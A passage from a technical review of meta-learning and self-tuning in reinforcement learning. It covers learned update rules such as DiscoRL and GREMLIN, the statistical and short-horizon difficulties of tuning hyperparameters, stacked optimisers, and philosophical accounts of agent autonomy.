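Lange and Sprekeler also worked out when an agent should ignore its experience and follow a fixed habit. Their agent chooses T times between two options. One always pays 0. The other pays an average of μ, which is drawn anew for each lifetime from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ. Individual rewards vary around μ with a standard deviation of σₗ. If the agent tries the uncertain option n times and then commits to whichever option looks better, its expected total reward is

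−n + (T − n) · E[μ · p(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after n tries and p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that this estimate is positive. The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is what the agent gains from the result.

When σₚ = 1 and σₗ = 3, the uncertain option is better in 16% of lifetimes. Trying it twenty times lowers total reward by 20 on average, then adds about 0.046 for each remaining choice. Over 1,000 choices, that later gain is about 45, so exploring is worthwhile. Over 100 choices, it is less than 4, and no other fixed number of tries gives a net gain either, so the agent should always take the safe option, even though it will sometimes miss a better one.

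Small differences between tasks, rewards too noisy to learn from quickly, and a short lifetime therefore all favour a fixed habit over learning. The change between the two strategies is abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 recurrent networks under different conditions, and the networks broadly reproduced the calculated boundary. Chance also mattered near the boundary. Of 1,000 networks trained where learning was slightly better, some explored and others never tried the uncertain option.

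The result also shows a weakness of recurrent learners. In the mazes, agents trained with one lifetime length did worse when their lifetime was much longer or shorter. An agent that had learned to take the small reward would keep taking it however long it lived. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that the time between changes in an environment has a similar effect to lifetime length.

### What happens on an unfamiliar task

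Meta-learning moves most of the effort to before the agent is deployed. A self-tuning agent has to test settings while it works, whereas a meta-trained agent starts with a way to learn. The drawback is that this way of learning reflects the training tasks.

| Method | What it learns | Experience it learns from | On a task unlike any before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning | A few settings | One lifetime | Keeps adjusting them, but slowly |
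| MAML | Starting parameters | Many tasks | Ordinary learning continues, perhaps from a poor start |
| Recurrent learner | A learning algorithm, stored in fixed weights | Many tasks | May adapt in the wrong way and cannot correct its algorithm |
| Learned update rule | The formula that changes an agent's parameters | Many agents and tasks | The agent keeps learning, but by a rule that may not suit the task |

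Suppose the biologist finds three insects that average 40 cm. The optimal estimate under the original assumptions is 36 cm, because a species that large should almost never occur. A trained network might do even worse, since it was not trained on such lengths. A self-tuning running estimate would repeatedly err in the same direction, and a rule such as IDBD would raise the learning rate in response.

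Designers can combine the approaches. A self-tuning agent could begin with meta-trained parameters, and a recurrent learner's weights could keep changing after training. But the usual tests of recurrent learners keep the weights fixed, so they measure only the adaptation that training built in.

### DiscoRL: learning the whole update rule

Learning an update rule automates more of the designer's work than learning a starting point does. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained such a rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), entirely on toy environments. Agents that used it also learned to play Atari games reasonably well. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented DiscoRL, a much larger successor from Google DeepMind, in *Nature*.

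In DiscoRL, a neural network, the meta-network, replaces the usual formulas for updating an agent. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then adjusts its parameters to move towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the meta-network can define new quantities that are useful for learning. An ordinary agent predicts value because its designers chose it.

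The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Discovery then repeats four steps:

1. Many agents play in different environments, all using the same meta-network.
2. Each agent updates its parameters towards the meta-network's targets.
3. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform and differentiates this through their updates to get a meta-gradient.
4. It combines the agents' meta-gradients and adjusts the meta-network.

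During discovery, DiscoRL replaces agents after a limited lifetime, so its rule has to work for both new and experienced agents. Once discovery is finished, the rule is fixed and used to train new agents, whereas FRODO learned its targets within one agent's lifetime.

The DeepMind team trained one version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL outperformed or matched leading human-designed algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and the rule improved as the team added more varied environments. Some of its invented predictions were about upcoming large rewards, and others were about how random the agent's policy would become.

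Good results on unseen games show that the rule is not just fitted to Atari. But discovering such a rule takes a lot of computation. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best rule, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Like a large hyperparameter search, discovery makes sense when many later agents will use the result.

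### What the rule remembers

The Disco103 rule's weights are fixed after discovery, but its recurrent memory changes over an agent's life. The rule could therefore adjust how an agent learns without changing any explicit setting. Luo (2026) tested this in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* by erasing, freezing or replacing the memory while agents learned.

Whether the memory helped agents cope with rewards of different sizes depended on the game. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant. With the memory intact, agents got at least 80% of the way from a random player's score to the best possible score for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, they managed this only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. In a small version of *Breakout*, erasing the memory did not narrow the range.

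Agents did not always need the memory to keep changing. In a larger version of Catch, they scored 0.97 with the normal memory, 0.95 when Luo froze it after 400 updates, and 0.79 when Luo kept erasing it. When Luo reversed what the agents saw in another test, those with a frozen memory recovered just as well as those with a changing one, because they were still updating their own parameters.

Luo's most useful result is that Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN after the controls in Catch were reversed because it kept less outdated experience. DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, had been learning from a larger store of past experience, much of it from before the reversal. When Luo made the stores equal in size, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo cleared the stored experience at the reversal. The original comparison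 therefore gave no evidence that Disco103's rule was better at adapting.

### Generated games and adapting partners

DiscoRL still depends on people to supply a wide range of games. In November 2026 Gaspard tested whether randomly generated games could replace these. In GREMLIN, one random neural network determines how each game's state changes, and two others determine the rewards. An agent loses half a point each time it departs from a hidden random strategy, and gains or loses up to half a point depending on the state it reaches. Gaspard kept games in which a short run of a DQN variant beat simple action patterns, and used 16 of them to train a rule from scratch.

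The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 games in the study: the 16 training games, four other generated games and six designed by people. On the four new generated games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table gives average scores on the human-designed games after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
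|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Some of what GREMLIN learned carried over to unfamiliar games, but DQN beat it on all six. The generated games reward the agent at every step and always last 128 steps, so they offer little practice with distant rewards. Gaspard also used less than 1% as much experience as Disco57 needed. The study included only one discovery run, so it cannot separate these causes or show how reliably the method works.

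Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. These agents were small, trained briefly, and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, so the result does not contradict DiscoRL's published scores. But a rule with excellent benchmark results can still lose to an older algorithm under different conditions.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026), from the same month, tested Disco103 in a situation that its training had not included: the agent had a teammate that was also learning. Each agent's improvement changes the task for the other, so neither faces a stable environment.

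Team scores were a poor measure of what the agent had learned. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent's own changes had not helped it work with that partner.

Disco103 did better in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which players must avoid blocking each other. MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation for teams, scored 18.5 with its usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because its agents had learned habits that worked only with each other. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided with them less than half as often.

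The best training method depended on the task. When agents had to fly in formation through wind, Disco103 did much better if its partner learned from their shared experience than if the partner learned in a separate simulation. In longer navigation training, Disco103 and its unfamiliar partners completed 56% of tasks after separate learning, compared with 46% after shared learning.

### Which way of finding an algorithm works best

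DiscoRL represents its rule as a neural network and improves it with meta-gradients. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several alternatives in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They trained neural networks to replace parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trained other networks or fitted short mathematical formulas to imitate them. They also used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose new algorithms as code and revise them based on the results.

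The language model needed far fewer trials and produced rules that people could read. When it replaced part of the loss in proximal policy optimisation, its proposals did worst on the training tasks and best on unfamiliar ones. They stayed close to the original algorithm, which already works on many tasks. But the model failed badly with a feed-forward version of OPEN, a learned optimiser with many unusual inputs. Only neural networks could use so much information well, though they needed a lot of experience and were almost impossible to interpret.

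Copying a learned rule into a new network of the same size sometimes improved its results on unfamiliar tasks and required no extra play. Copying it into a formula rarely helped, because finding a suitable formula became too difficult as the number of inputs grew.

Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. The language-model results will probably date fastest, since o3-mini is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Another limitation, which has less to do with the model's ability, is that its proposed optimisers used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment. Finding a new algorithm therefore did not remove the need for hyperparameter search. The same group has since released *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates tasks for testing systems that discover algorithms.

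### Minds as trained networks or adjustable settings

Cognitive scientists disagree about which kind of meta-learning better models the mind. Binz and colleagues favour networks that learn a whole learning algorithm. Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024), in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, prefer models that adjust a few settings, an approach they trace to Doya's work on neuromodulators.

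The best argument for trained networks is that they can show what good learning looks like in situations too complicated to describe mathematically. A Bayesian model of the insect problem needs explicit assumptions about how lengths vary. But length also depends on climate, genetics and age, and nobody can write down the full relationship, whereas a network needs only a large collection of measurements. Researchers could also train a network on decisions from everyday life and compare its behaviour with how people behave.

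Researchers can also limit the network's size to study learners with few resources. Binz and colleagues cite work by Dasgupta and colleagues, who trained a network with a single hidden unit on probability problems. The network reproduced several human errors, including the tendency to neglect how common something is in general. This suggests that limited capacity may produce such errors without anyone building each one into the model.

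Vriens and colleagues object that a network can reproduce behaviour without explaining it. Such models can have billions of adjustable weights that do not clearly correspond to memory, attention or any other mental process. If a network fails to match an experiment, researchers can change its size or training tasks and try again, so it is hard to say which result would prove the theory wrong.

Their alternative, the reinforcement meta-learner, has parts that correspond to particular brain areas. One part represents the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and monitors how much reward the model receives. When reward falls, this part can trigger the release of more dopamine and noradrenaline, which make other parts of the model work more effectively. This boost carries a penalty, so the model learns how much to use. The model explains why learning rates change with volatility,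 and predicts how brain activity, chemical release and behaviour, all of which experimenters can measure, should vary together.

The objection is strongest against very large networks. Wang's network was small enough for the team to find units that tracked volatility and show that suppressing them slowed learning. The theory behind it also holds that, in the brain, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. A recent experiment with rats fits that account. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex of rats learning a new rule about how food sources ran out and refilled. As the rats learned, activity there changed in ways that altered how their brains updated the value of each option.

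The disagreement is partly about what a model is for. Binz and colleagues mainly want a standard of good learning to compare people with, and deliberately set aside how the learner acquired its algorithm. Vriens and colleagues want to know which parts of the brain do the adjusting. Both accounts could be right about the brain, because a prefrontal network that has learned how to learn might still depend on dopamine and noradrenaline to control how strongly it responds to each new reward. Recording prefrontal activity while changing the levels of those chemicals would help separate their effects.

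## Why learning the settings is difficult

Every method described so far has to estimate how well an agent would do with a different setting. This is difficult because the evidence arrives slowly, performance also changes for reasons unrelated to the setting, and some effects of a setting appear only long after the agent has used it. The tuning layer also has its own settings, which somebody has to choose.

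### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of trials with one setting and in 85% with another. A standard formula gives the number of trials it needs with each setting to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.80 and 0.85, n is about 900 trials per setting, so testing ten candidate values takes about 9,000 trials. Telling 0.50 from 0.80 takes 36 trials per setting, while telling 0.80 from 0.81 takes about 25,000. An agent can therefore rule out much worse settings quickly, but it needs many more trials to choose between similar ones.

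Scores from complete training runs are noisy too. Adkins and colleagues made 200 runs for each combination of settings because the distribution of scores is often lopsided and has several peaks. Their study took 4.3 million runs of about 3 million steps each.

An agent can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept by using the value that has done best so far. Suppose one of ten values gives a success rate of 0.85 and the other nine give 0.80. The best value has the highest average about 42% of the time after 100 trials with each value, and about 98% of the time after 900.

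How much an agent gains from learning a setting depends on how long conditions last. In the table, the best value changes whenever conditions change, and the agent starts testing again from scratch. The last two rows compare this agent with one that has a constant 80% success rate.

| | World changes every 2,000 trials | World changes every 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials spent on testing | 1,000 | 9,000 |
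| Chance of picking the best value | 42% | 98% |
| Extra successes between changes | 26 | 4,500 |
| Extra successes if the agent knew the best value | 100 | 5,000 |

In the slowly changing world, the agent gets 90% of the possible benefit. In the fast one, the full test would never finish, and a quick test gets about a quarter of the benefit. Testing can also do harm: if five of the ten values had a success rate of only 0.40, trying each of them 100 times would lose 200 successes. Dropping each one after about 20 trials would reduce the loss to 40, but the agent would only roughly break even, so a tolerable fixed value would be about as good as tuning.

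Meta-gradients can respond faster because they get some information from every update. Each derivative is noisy, however, and may also have systematic errors.

### Performance changes for many reasons

More trials do not help if something else changes at the same time as the setting, which is nearly always the case in reinforcement learning. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* that the agent's training data depend on its current policy, so the learning problem changes as the agent improves.

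Suppose an agent's success rate rises steadily from 0.70 to 0.80 over 1,800 trials, only because it is learning its task. It uses setting A for the first 900 trials and setting B for the rest. Even if the two settings work equally well, B's average will be 0.05 higher, and the test described above will usually indicate that B is better.

Switching between the settings every 100 trials would shrink this false difference to about 0.006, and using them in the order A, B, B, A would cancel a steady trend. But a setting can affect performance after its turn ends, so damage done by A can count against B. This can happen in a bandit that tunes learning rates. Each turn therefore has to be long enough for such effects to fade, which slows the comparison and leaves more time for the world to change.

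### Separate time scales

One remedy is to change the settings much more slowly than the base level learns. The base level then has time to settle under each setting before the meta-level evaluates the result. When an agent tunes several settings, each can change at its own pace. In projective simulation, for example, the damping network waited five times as long as the glow network.

The delays multiply with each added layer. If the base level takes 1,000 steps to settle and each further layer is ten times slower, the first layer above the base can change its setting every 10,000 steps and the second only every 100,000. The second layer therefore cannot keep up with an environment that changes every 50,000 steps.

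Meta-gradient methods usually adjust the settings after every update, so they rely on small steps rather than long waits between adjustments. *Meta-Policy Gradients*, an online survey, suggests tuning the ratio between the two levels' learning rates or limiting how far one update can move the policy. Both measures keep the base level's targets from changing faster than it can learn them, but the ratio is another number to choose.

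### Fresh data and parallel copies

Evaluations can also be misleading when the same chance variation affects both an update and its evaluation. Meta-gradient methods therefore evaluate each update on new experience, a procedure called online cross-validation.

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned a neural network's learning rate by looking five updates ahead. When all five updates used the same batch of examples, the learning rate became very large and training became unstable. Fresh data prevent this error, but they don't help if the world changes between the update and the evaluation.

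Running two copies of the agent side by side deals with that problem. Both copies learn for the same length of time and go through the same changes, so their scores differ only because of the settings and chance. Giving both copies the same random events reduces the effect of chance. If the correlation between their results is 0.8, comparing 0.80 with 0.85 takes about 185 trials per setting instead of 900.

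Elfwing and colleagues could run 12 copies because their agents played simulated games. A factory robot has only one body and one environment, but it can still copy its parameters in memory, make a trial update with each of two learning rates, and compare the results on the same new data. This works for settings that change how the agent learns from its experience, but not for exploration settings, which mainly affect what experience it collects.

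### Judging a setting too early

Exploration lowers reward now and raises it later. Suppose exploring lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 per step for 100 steps, then leads to a better habit that adds 0.05 per step. The agent is 10 behind after 100 steps, breaks even after 300, and is 35 ahead after 1,000. A meta-level that compares rewards over 100 steps will cut exploration every time, however accurately it measures them.

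Learning rates have a similar problem, which Wu and colleagues named short-horizon bias. As in the noisy problem from *Reinforcement Teaching*, a low rate soon reduces the noise in steep directions but makes little progress in shallow ones. A small example has two parameters, a and b, and the loss

½(a² + 0.001b²).

The learner's measurement of the slope for *a* has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Relative to its distance from the best value, *b* moves a thousand times more slowly than *a*. In the table, *b* starts at about 32, where it contributes 0.5 to the loss, and *a* starts with the fluctuation that a learning rate of 0.5 produces.

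| Learning rate | Average loss after 100 steps | Average loss after 5,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 throughout | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 for 5,000 steps, then 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

A meta-level with a 100-step horizon selects 0.02. If it selects 0.02 every time, it ends up with about 37 times the loss of the best schedule in the table.

Wu's team studied a version with 1,000 directions and also tuned momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. The expected loss after 250 steps was 4.25 with a schedule optimised for all 250 steps, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 63.86 with a schedule that always minimised the loss after the next step. Tuning only for the next step was therefore worse than keeping the settings fixed. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

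The bias appears only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the step-by-step schedule matched the optimised one. With noise but equal curvature in every direction, Wu and colleagues proved that the step-by-step choice of learning rate is optimal for a learner without momentum. Larger batches of data, which reduce noise, and methods that even out the curvature should therefore reduce the bias.

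The same bias appeared in neural networks. Wu's team used different look-ahead periods to choose schedules for a network that recognised handwritten digits, then trained it for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen by looking 100 steps ahead gave a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one chosen by looking 20,000 steps ahead. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the shorter look-ahead still left the network badly undertrained. When the team tuned the learning rate during training, using fresh data and a five-step look-ahead, the rate quickly fell to a very low value from every starting point.

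The team also warns that a weak tuning method can hide the bias. If the method moves too slowly to reach the short-sighted optimum, the learning rate may happen to stay at a useful value, and a better tuning method would then make the agent perform worse.

These results may not contradict the gains that Xu's and Zahavy's agents made by looking one update ahead, because those agents did not tune the optimiser's learning rate or momentum directly. Zahavy's outer loss also included a fixed entropy bonus, which rewards randomness immediately rather than only after exploration leads to higher returns.

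### Errors in longer gradients

Looking further ahead could solve this, but a derivative through many updates takes more memory and is noisier. It can also be wrong on average, for two reasons that Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) identified in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

One is that noise in the update does not average out in the meta-gradient. Suppose an update without noise would move a parameter to 1, but the real update moves it to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the slope of the outer objective at θ is θ², the slope at 1 is 1, but the average of the slopes at 0.5 and 1.5 is 1.25. Liu and colleagues call this compositional bias and show that it is at most

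C[(1 + αc)ᴷ − 1] · σ/(c√n).

K is the number of updates, n is the number of episodes sampled for each update, and σ measures the noise in the base level's gradient. The constants C and c limit how quickly the slopes can change. If αc is 0.1, the expression in square brackets rises from 0.1 for one update to 1.59 for ten, so keeping the limit on the error unchanged would take about 250 times as many episodes per update. The true error may be much smaller than this limit. It is also measured only against an ideal learner whose updates contain no noise, and a real agent cannot avoid noisy updates.

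The other error comes from differentiating through two or more updates. The first update changes the parameters from which the second one starts, so the calculation needs second derivatives of the expected reward. Standard software computes these from a loss on recorded episodes. The resulting first derivative is correct, but the second is missing a part because the calculation ignores that a different policy would have produced different episodes. Liu and colleagues call this error multi-step Hessian bias, the Hessian being the table of second derivatives. Methods that differentiate through only one update avoid it if the settings are separate from the base level's parameters, as γ and λ are.

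Both errors can be partly reduced. Reusing older episodes makes the update less noisy if the agent corrects for changes in its policy, but large corrections add noise. A modified loss, the low-variance curvature estimator, reduces the error in the second derivatives without changing the base level's update. In small problems where Liu's team could calculate the exact meta-gradient, standard estimates through five updates correlated weakly with it, while estimates using the modified loss still correlated fairly strongly.

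The team also tuned γ and λ on eight Atari games by looking three updates ahead. The correction improved results substantially. Without it, the tuned agent did worse than the same algorithm with fixed settings, so tuning with a longer look-ahead can be worse than not tuning.

### A target from further ahead

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead without differentiating through every update. Their method has three steps:

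1. The agent makes K updates with its current settings.
2. It makes L − 1 more updates with the learned settings and one final update on a fixed objective. The resulting agent is the target.
3. It changes the settings so that the first K updates would have brought its policy closer to the target's policy.

The agent treats the target as fixed, so it differentiates only through the first K updates. Temporal-difference learning similarly treats the value estimates in its targets as fixed.

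For example, an estimate that moves from 0 towards 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 0.1 after one update and about 0.34 after three more. A higher learning rate would have brought the estimate closer to 0.34 on the first update, so the learning rate rises.

Flennerhag's team tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two coloured objects. Collecting one gave a reward of 1 and the other −1, and these rewards swapped every 100,000 steps. The agent had no memory of earlier phases, so it had to explore again after each swap. A small network set the agent's entropy weight based on its recent rewards.

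Ordinary meta-gradients and the new method both beat the best fixed entropy weight, but ordinary meta-gradients needed an entropy bonus in the outer objective to do so. Without it, they kept making the policy less random until the agent could no longer adapt. Looking further ahead did not clearly help them. The new method did not need the bonus when L was 7, but it was just as short-sighted when L was 1.

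The method can also tune ε, the fraction of random actions, which ordinary meta-gradients cannot tune. The agent trains its action values for L more steps, then raises ε if the action with the highest estimated value has changed and lowers it if not. This clearly outperformed the best fixed ε in the grid.

On 57 Atari games, Flennerhag and colleagues changed only how STACX learns its settings. The median score rose from about 350% of human level to about 500% with L = 1, and to about 610% with L = 4 and some other adjustments. Only about 30% of the improvement came from looking further ahead, which reduces short-horizon bias. The rest came from a better-behaved measure of progress, including using a standard optimiser to compute the target.

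The target must also depend partly on something other than the learned settings. When the team used the learned entropy weight for every update that produced the target, including the last, more randomness made the target more random, and matching it required still more randomness. The entropy weight rose to its maximum and performance collapsed. Too large an L also slowed adaptation. With K = 1 and L = 7, the method's lookahead is only 112 steps, while the world changes every 100,000 steps, so the method cannot directly measure a benefit that takes thousands of steps to appear.

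Later work outside reinforcement learning supports the basic idea. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) trained networks to represent signals such as images after a few updates. Using a similar target consistently improved the results and made training more stable. Networks trained without it gained less from extra updates at test time, which suggests that their training had favored short-term progress.

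### Settings for the second layer

A tuning method removes the need to choose some settings but adds parameters of its own. In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and Doya count five extra parameters in their rule. All the settings the rule tunes share two of these, the time constants of the reward averages, but each setting needs its own values for the other three. Tuning α, β and γ could therefore mean choosing 2 + 3 × 3 = 11 numbers. Schweighofer and Doya ask whether the rule needs a third layer of learning to set these, or even more layers above that.

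Zahavy and colleagues list five values that STAC tunes and IMPALA leaves fixed. However, STAC still needs fixed versions of all five for its outer loss, plus starting values, settings for the optimiser that tunes them, and a weight for the penalty on policy changes. The researchers describe STACX as "not a fully parameter-free algorithm", but argue that it needs no more tuning than IMPALA because default values work for the added settings.

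The usual defence of a second layer is that performance should depend less on its settings than on those of the first, though it may have just as many. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to check such a claim for one setting, which is to plot performance against a wide range of values and see whether the curve is flat or has a narrow peak.

Adkins and colleagues propose a measure of sensitivity to many settings at once. It is the average score with settings tuned separately for each environment, minus the average score with the best single combination for all of them. Suppose combination A scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments, B scores 0.4 and 1.0, and C scores 0.7 and 0.8. Separate tuning picks A for the first environment and B for the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single combination is C, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

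They used this measure to find that some improvements to proximal policy optimisation may rely on more tuning. The changes they tested rescale an agent's inputs, value targets or advantages. Some were meant to make tuning easier, so designers cannot assume that sensitivity will be low.

The evidence that STACX is less sensitive than IMPALA to its settings is encouraging but limited. STACX lost less performance when the values were poor, but this result comes from only five games, with three runs each. It also beat IMPALA at most of the altered values, but this is weaker evidence because an agent could score 20 points higher at every value and still be just as sensitive.

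Zahavy's team also varied the starting values of the tuned settings from 0.99 to 0.999, and performance changed little. This range is wide for the discount factor, because it extends the agent's horizon from about 100 steps to 1,000, but it changes the loss weights by less than 1%. The test therefore hardly shows whether the starting values of the loss weights matter. The outer discount factor, γ′, can matter, as its large effect on Xu's agent showed.

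### Stacking optimisers

If each layer matters less than the one below, designers could add layers until the top one hardly matters. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, tried this with learning rates. The bottom layer adjusts a network's weights. The next adjusts the learning rate α by

α ← α + κ(g · g′),

where g and g′ are the last two gradients and κ is a step size. As in Sutton's rule, α rises when successive corrections agree. A third layer adjusts κ in the same way, a fourth adjusts the third layer's step size, and so on.

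Chandra's team tested how well a network recognised handwritten digits after a single pass through the training data. It reached 77.5% accuracy with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and 88.4% with one extra layer that also started at 0.01. The team then built taller stacks in which every layer started with the same step size. Up to five or six layers, each added layer let them start with a step size about ten times smaller and still get good results. Computing time grew only in proportion to the number of layers, and three or four were usually enough.

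A low value near the top does little harm. Suppose g · g′ averages 1 and α has to rise from 0.01 to 0.1. That takes 9 updates with κ = 0.01 and 90 with κ = 0.001. The single pass had about 200 updates, so α would reach 0.1 with either value.

Stacking makes it safe to start with a step size that is too low, but every stack did badly when the starting step size was above 100, however many layers it had. Chandra and colleagues suggest that tiny steps leave a consistent signal to speed up, while huge steps make the loss too erratic to give a useful signal.

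Stacking is much less practical for methods that compare outcomes. If a bandit needs 9,000 trials to choose among ten values, a second bandit that tests ten versions of the first one ten times each needs 900,000 trials. Extra levels can also make learning less stable. In a related technique, where networks generate the weights of other networks, *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) reports that training became less stable as the chain of generators grew, and that longer chains needed lower learning rates.

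Adding layers to Chandra's stack also does not fix short-horizon bias. Each layer is set up to reduce the loss at the next step, so in a long training run the whole stack could settle on a learning rate that is too low. A test of 200 updates is too short to reveal this.

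## What an agent gains in autonomy and what stays with its designers

People still choose the settings of an agent's top tuning layer, however many layers it has. Researchers nevertheless present self-tuning as a step towards autonomy. Makmal and colleagues write that people usually adjust a learner's parameters for each task, whereas an autonomous agent should adjust its own. Doya had already observed in 1999 that animals do this without a supervisor. How far self-tuning makes an agent autonomous depends on the definition of autonomy.

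### Three meanings of autonomy

An agent can be autonomous in the sense that it works well without a human tuner, or in the sense that it copes with a world its designers did not foresee. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats the second ability as a sign of agency. Its example is Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he might change his watering habits and still get the lawn he wants, whereas a sprinkler on a timer would keep watering as before.

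In the most demanding sense, an autonomous agent chooses its own ends. *Free agents* describes a research project with roughly this aim. The project seeks to build an agent that acts on its own understanding of good and bad. An agent that only optimises a metric from its designer does not qualify, whether the metric is a reward, a loss or a utility function.

### Briegel's account of agency

Hans Briegel helped invent projective simulation and build the self-tuning agent based on it. In his 2011 paper, *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, he asks how anything that obeys physical law could act freely. An agent that follows a fixed program does not seem free, and adding random steps only makes it "the slave of a random program".

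Briegel argues that freedom needs room for manoeuvre, which projective simulation provides in two ways. The agent can recall an experience without acting on it at once, whereas a sea slug's memory only reshapes its reflexes. The agent can also recombine and vary its memories at random to produce actions it has never tried. These variations stay close to experience that has already proved useful, whereas random changes to an ordinary program would usually make it meaningless. Briegel does not claim to explain consciousness or conscious choice.

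Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, separate free agency from both mere behaviour and free will. An action is free in their sense if it is up to the agent, and they think many animals, and possibly future machines, can act this way. A cat that sits on a keyboard to get attention acts freely, and its owner might try to teach it not to, whereas shedding hair on the carpet is mere behaviour, which the owner might deal with by brushing the cat. Free will involves more, such as moral responsibility or conscious reflection.

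Briegel and Müller develop the same view further in *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), which describes agents as lasting physical things with active capacities and treats quantum indeterminism as a key resource for agency. A talk from the same year, *Agency as an emergent physical phenomenon*, adds that agency involves a body, learning and a history.

Self-tuning is neither necessary nor sufficient for the freedom that Briegel describes. An agent with hand-picked settings can still replay and recombine its memories. The self-tuning agents in the 2016 experiments went from percept to action in a single hop, so they had almost no opportunity to do this. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) interprets Briegel's notion of agency as action based on internal modelling, and a table of link weights is a very limited model.

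Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency requires control, and that an agent can acquire control only by learning. He compares three defenders in the invasion game. One has the right answers built in, one always moves at random, and one learns. Only the learner is a candidate for agency. It is not yet a candidate on its first move, because its designers have set everything except the outcome of a random draw, but after several rounds its link weights reflect its own history.

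Räz accepts that designers still determine the learner's network structure and learning rule, but adds that both could become more flexible. Self-tuning is a step in this direction. After many time windows, the damping rate d and the glow decay rate k also reflect the agent's own history, although the list of possible values for k does not.

### What designers still decide

In every family of methods, people define the task and what counts as success. A language-model agent used for tuning may redesign the training reward, but only to improve performance on a task that someone else set. The table lists what else designers fix.

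| Method | What the system adjusts | What designers fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Learning rate, temperature, discount factor | The two reward averages, their time constants, and the size and duration of the perturbations |
| Entropy target | Temperature | The target |
| Projective simulation | d and k | Ten values for k, two rules for d, both time windows, and an internal reward that records only whether performance rose or fell |
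| Bandit | Which option to use next | The menu, the payoff and how long old payoffs count |
| Meta-gradient | Smooth settings in the training loss | The outer objective, starting values and permitted ranges |
| Population | Settings and copied weights | The score, how often to compare agents and how far a setting can move at once |
| Learned update rule | The rule itself, before deployment | The training environments and the measure of success |

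Self-tuning makes an agent less dependent on a human tuner. Makmal and colleagues used the same constants for their agents in three different tasks, and conclude that nobody had to readjust them. This would not work for every task, because the length of the agents' time windows depends on the number of possible percepts. A camera with 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, so an agent that treated each image as a separate percept would never finish its first window.

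The agents also cope with some changes they do not know about in advance, but only if a good response lies within the range their designers provided. In the n-ship game, by the calculation that set limits on k for two, three and four ships, even the lowest available value, 0.1, would be too high for 26 ships. Some other changes require abilities that no setting can provide. For example, a defender that can move only left or right cannot block an attacker from above, however well it tunes its memory.

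None of these methods lets an agent choose its own ends, but some settings affect what it pursues, so the line between means and ends is less clear than it appears in the table.

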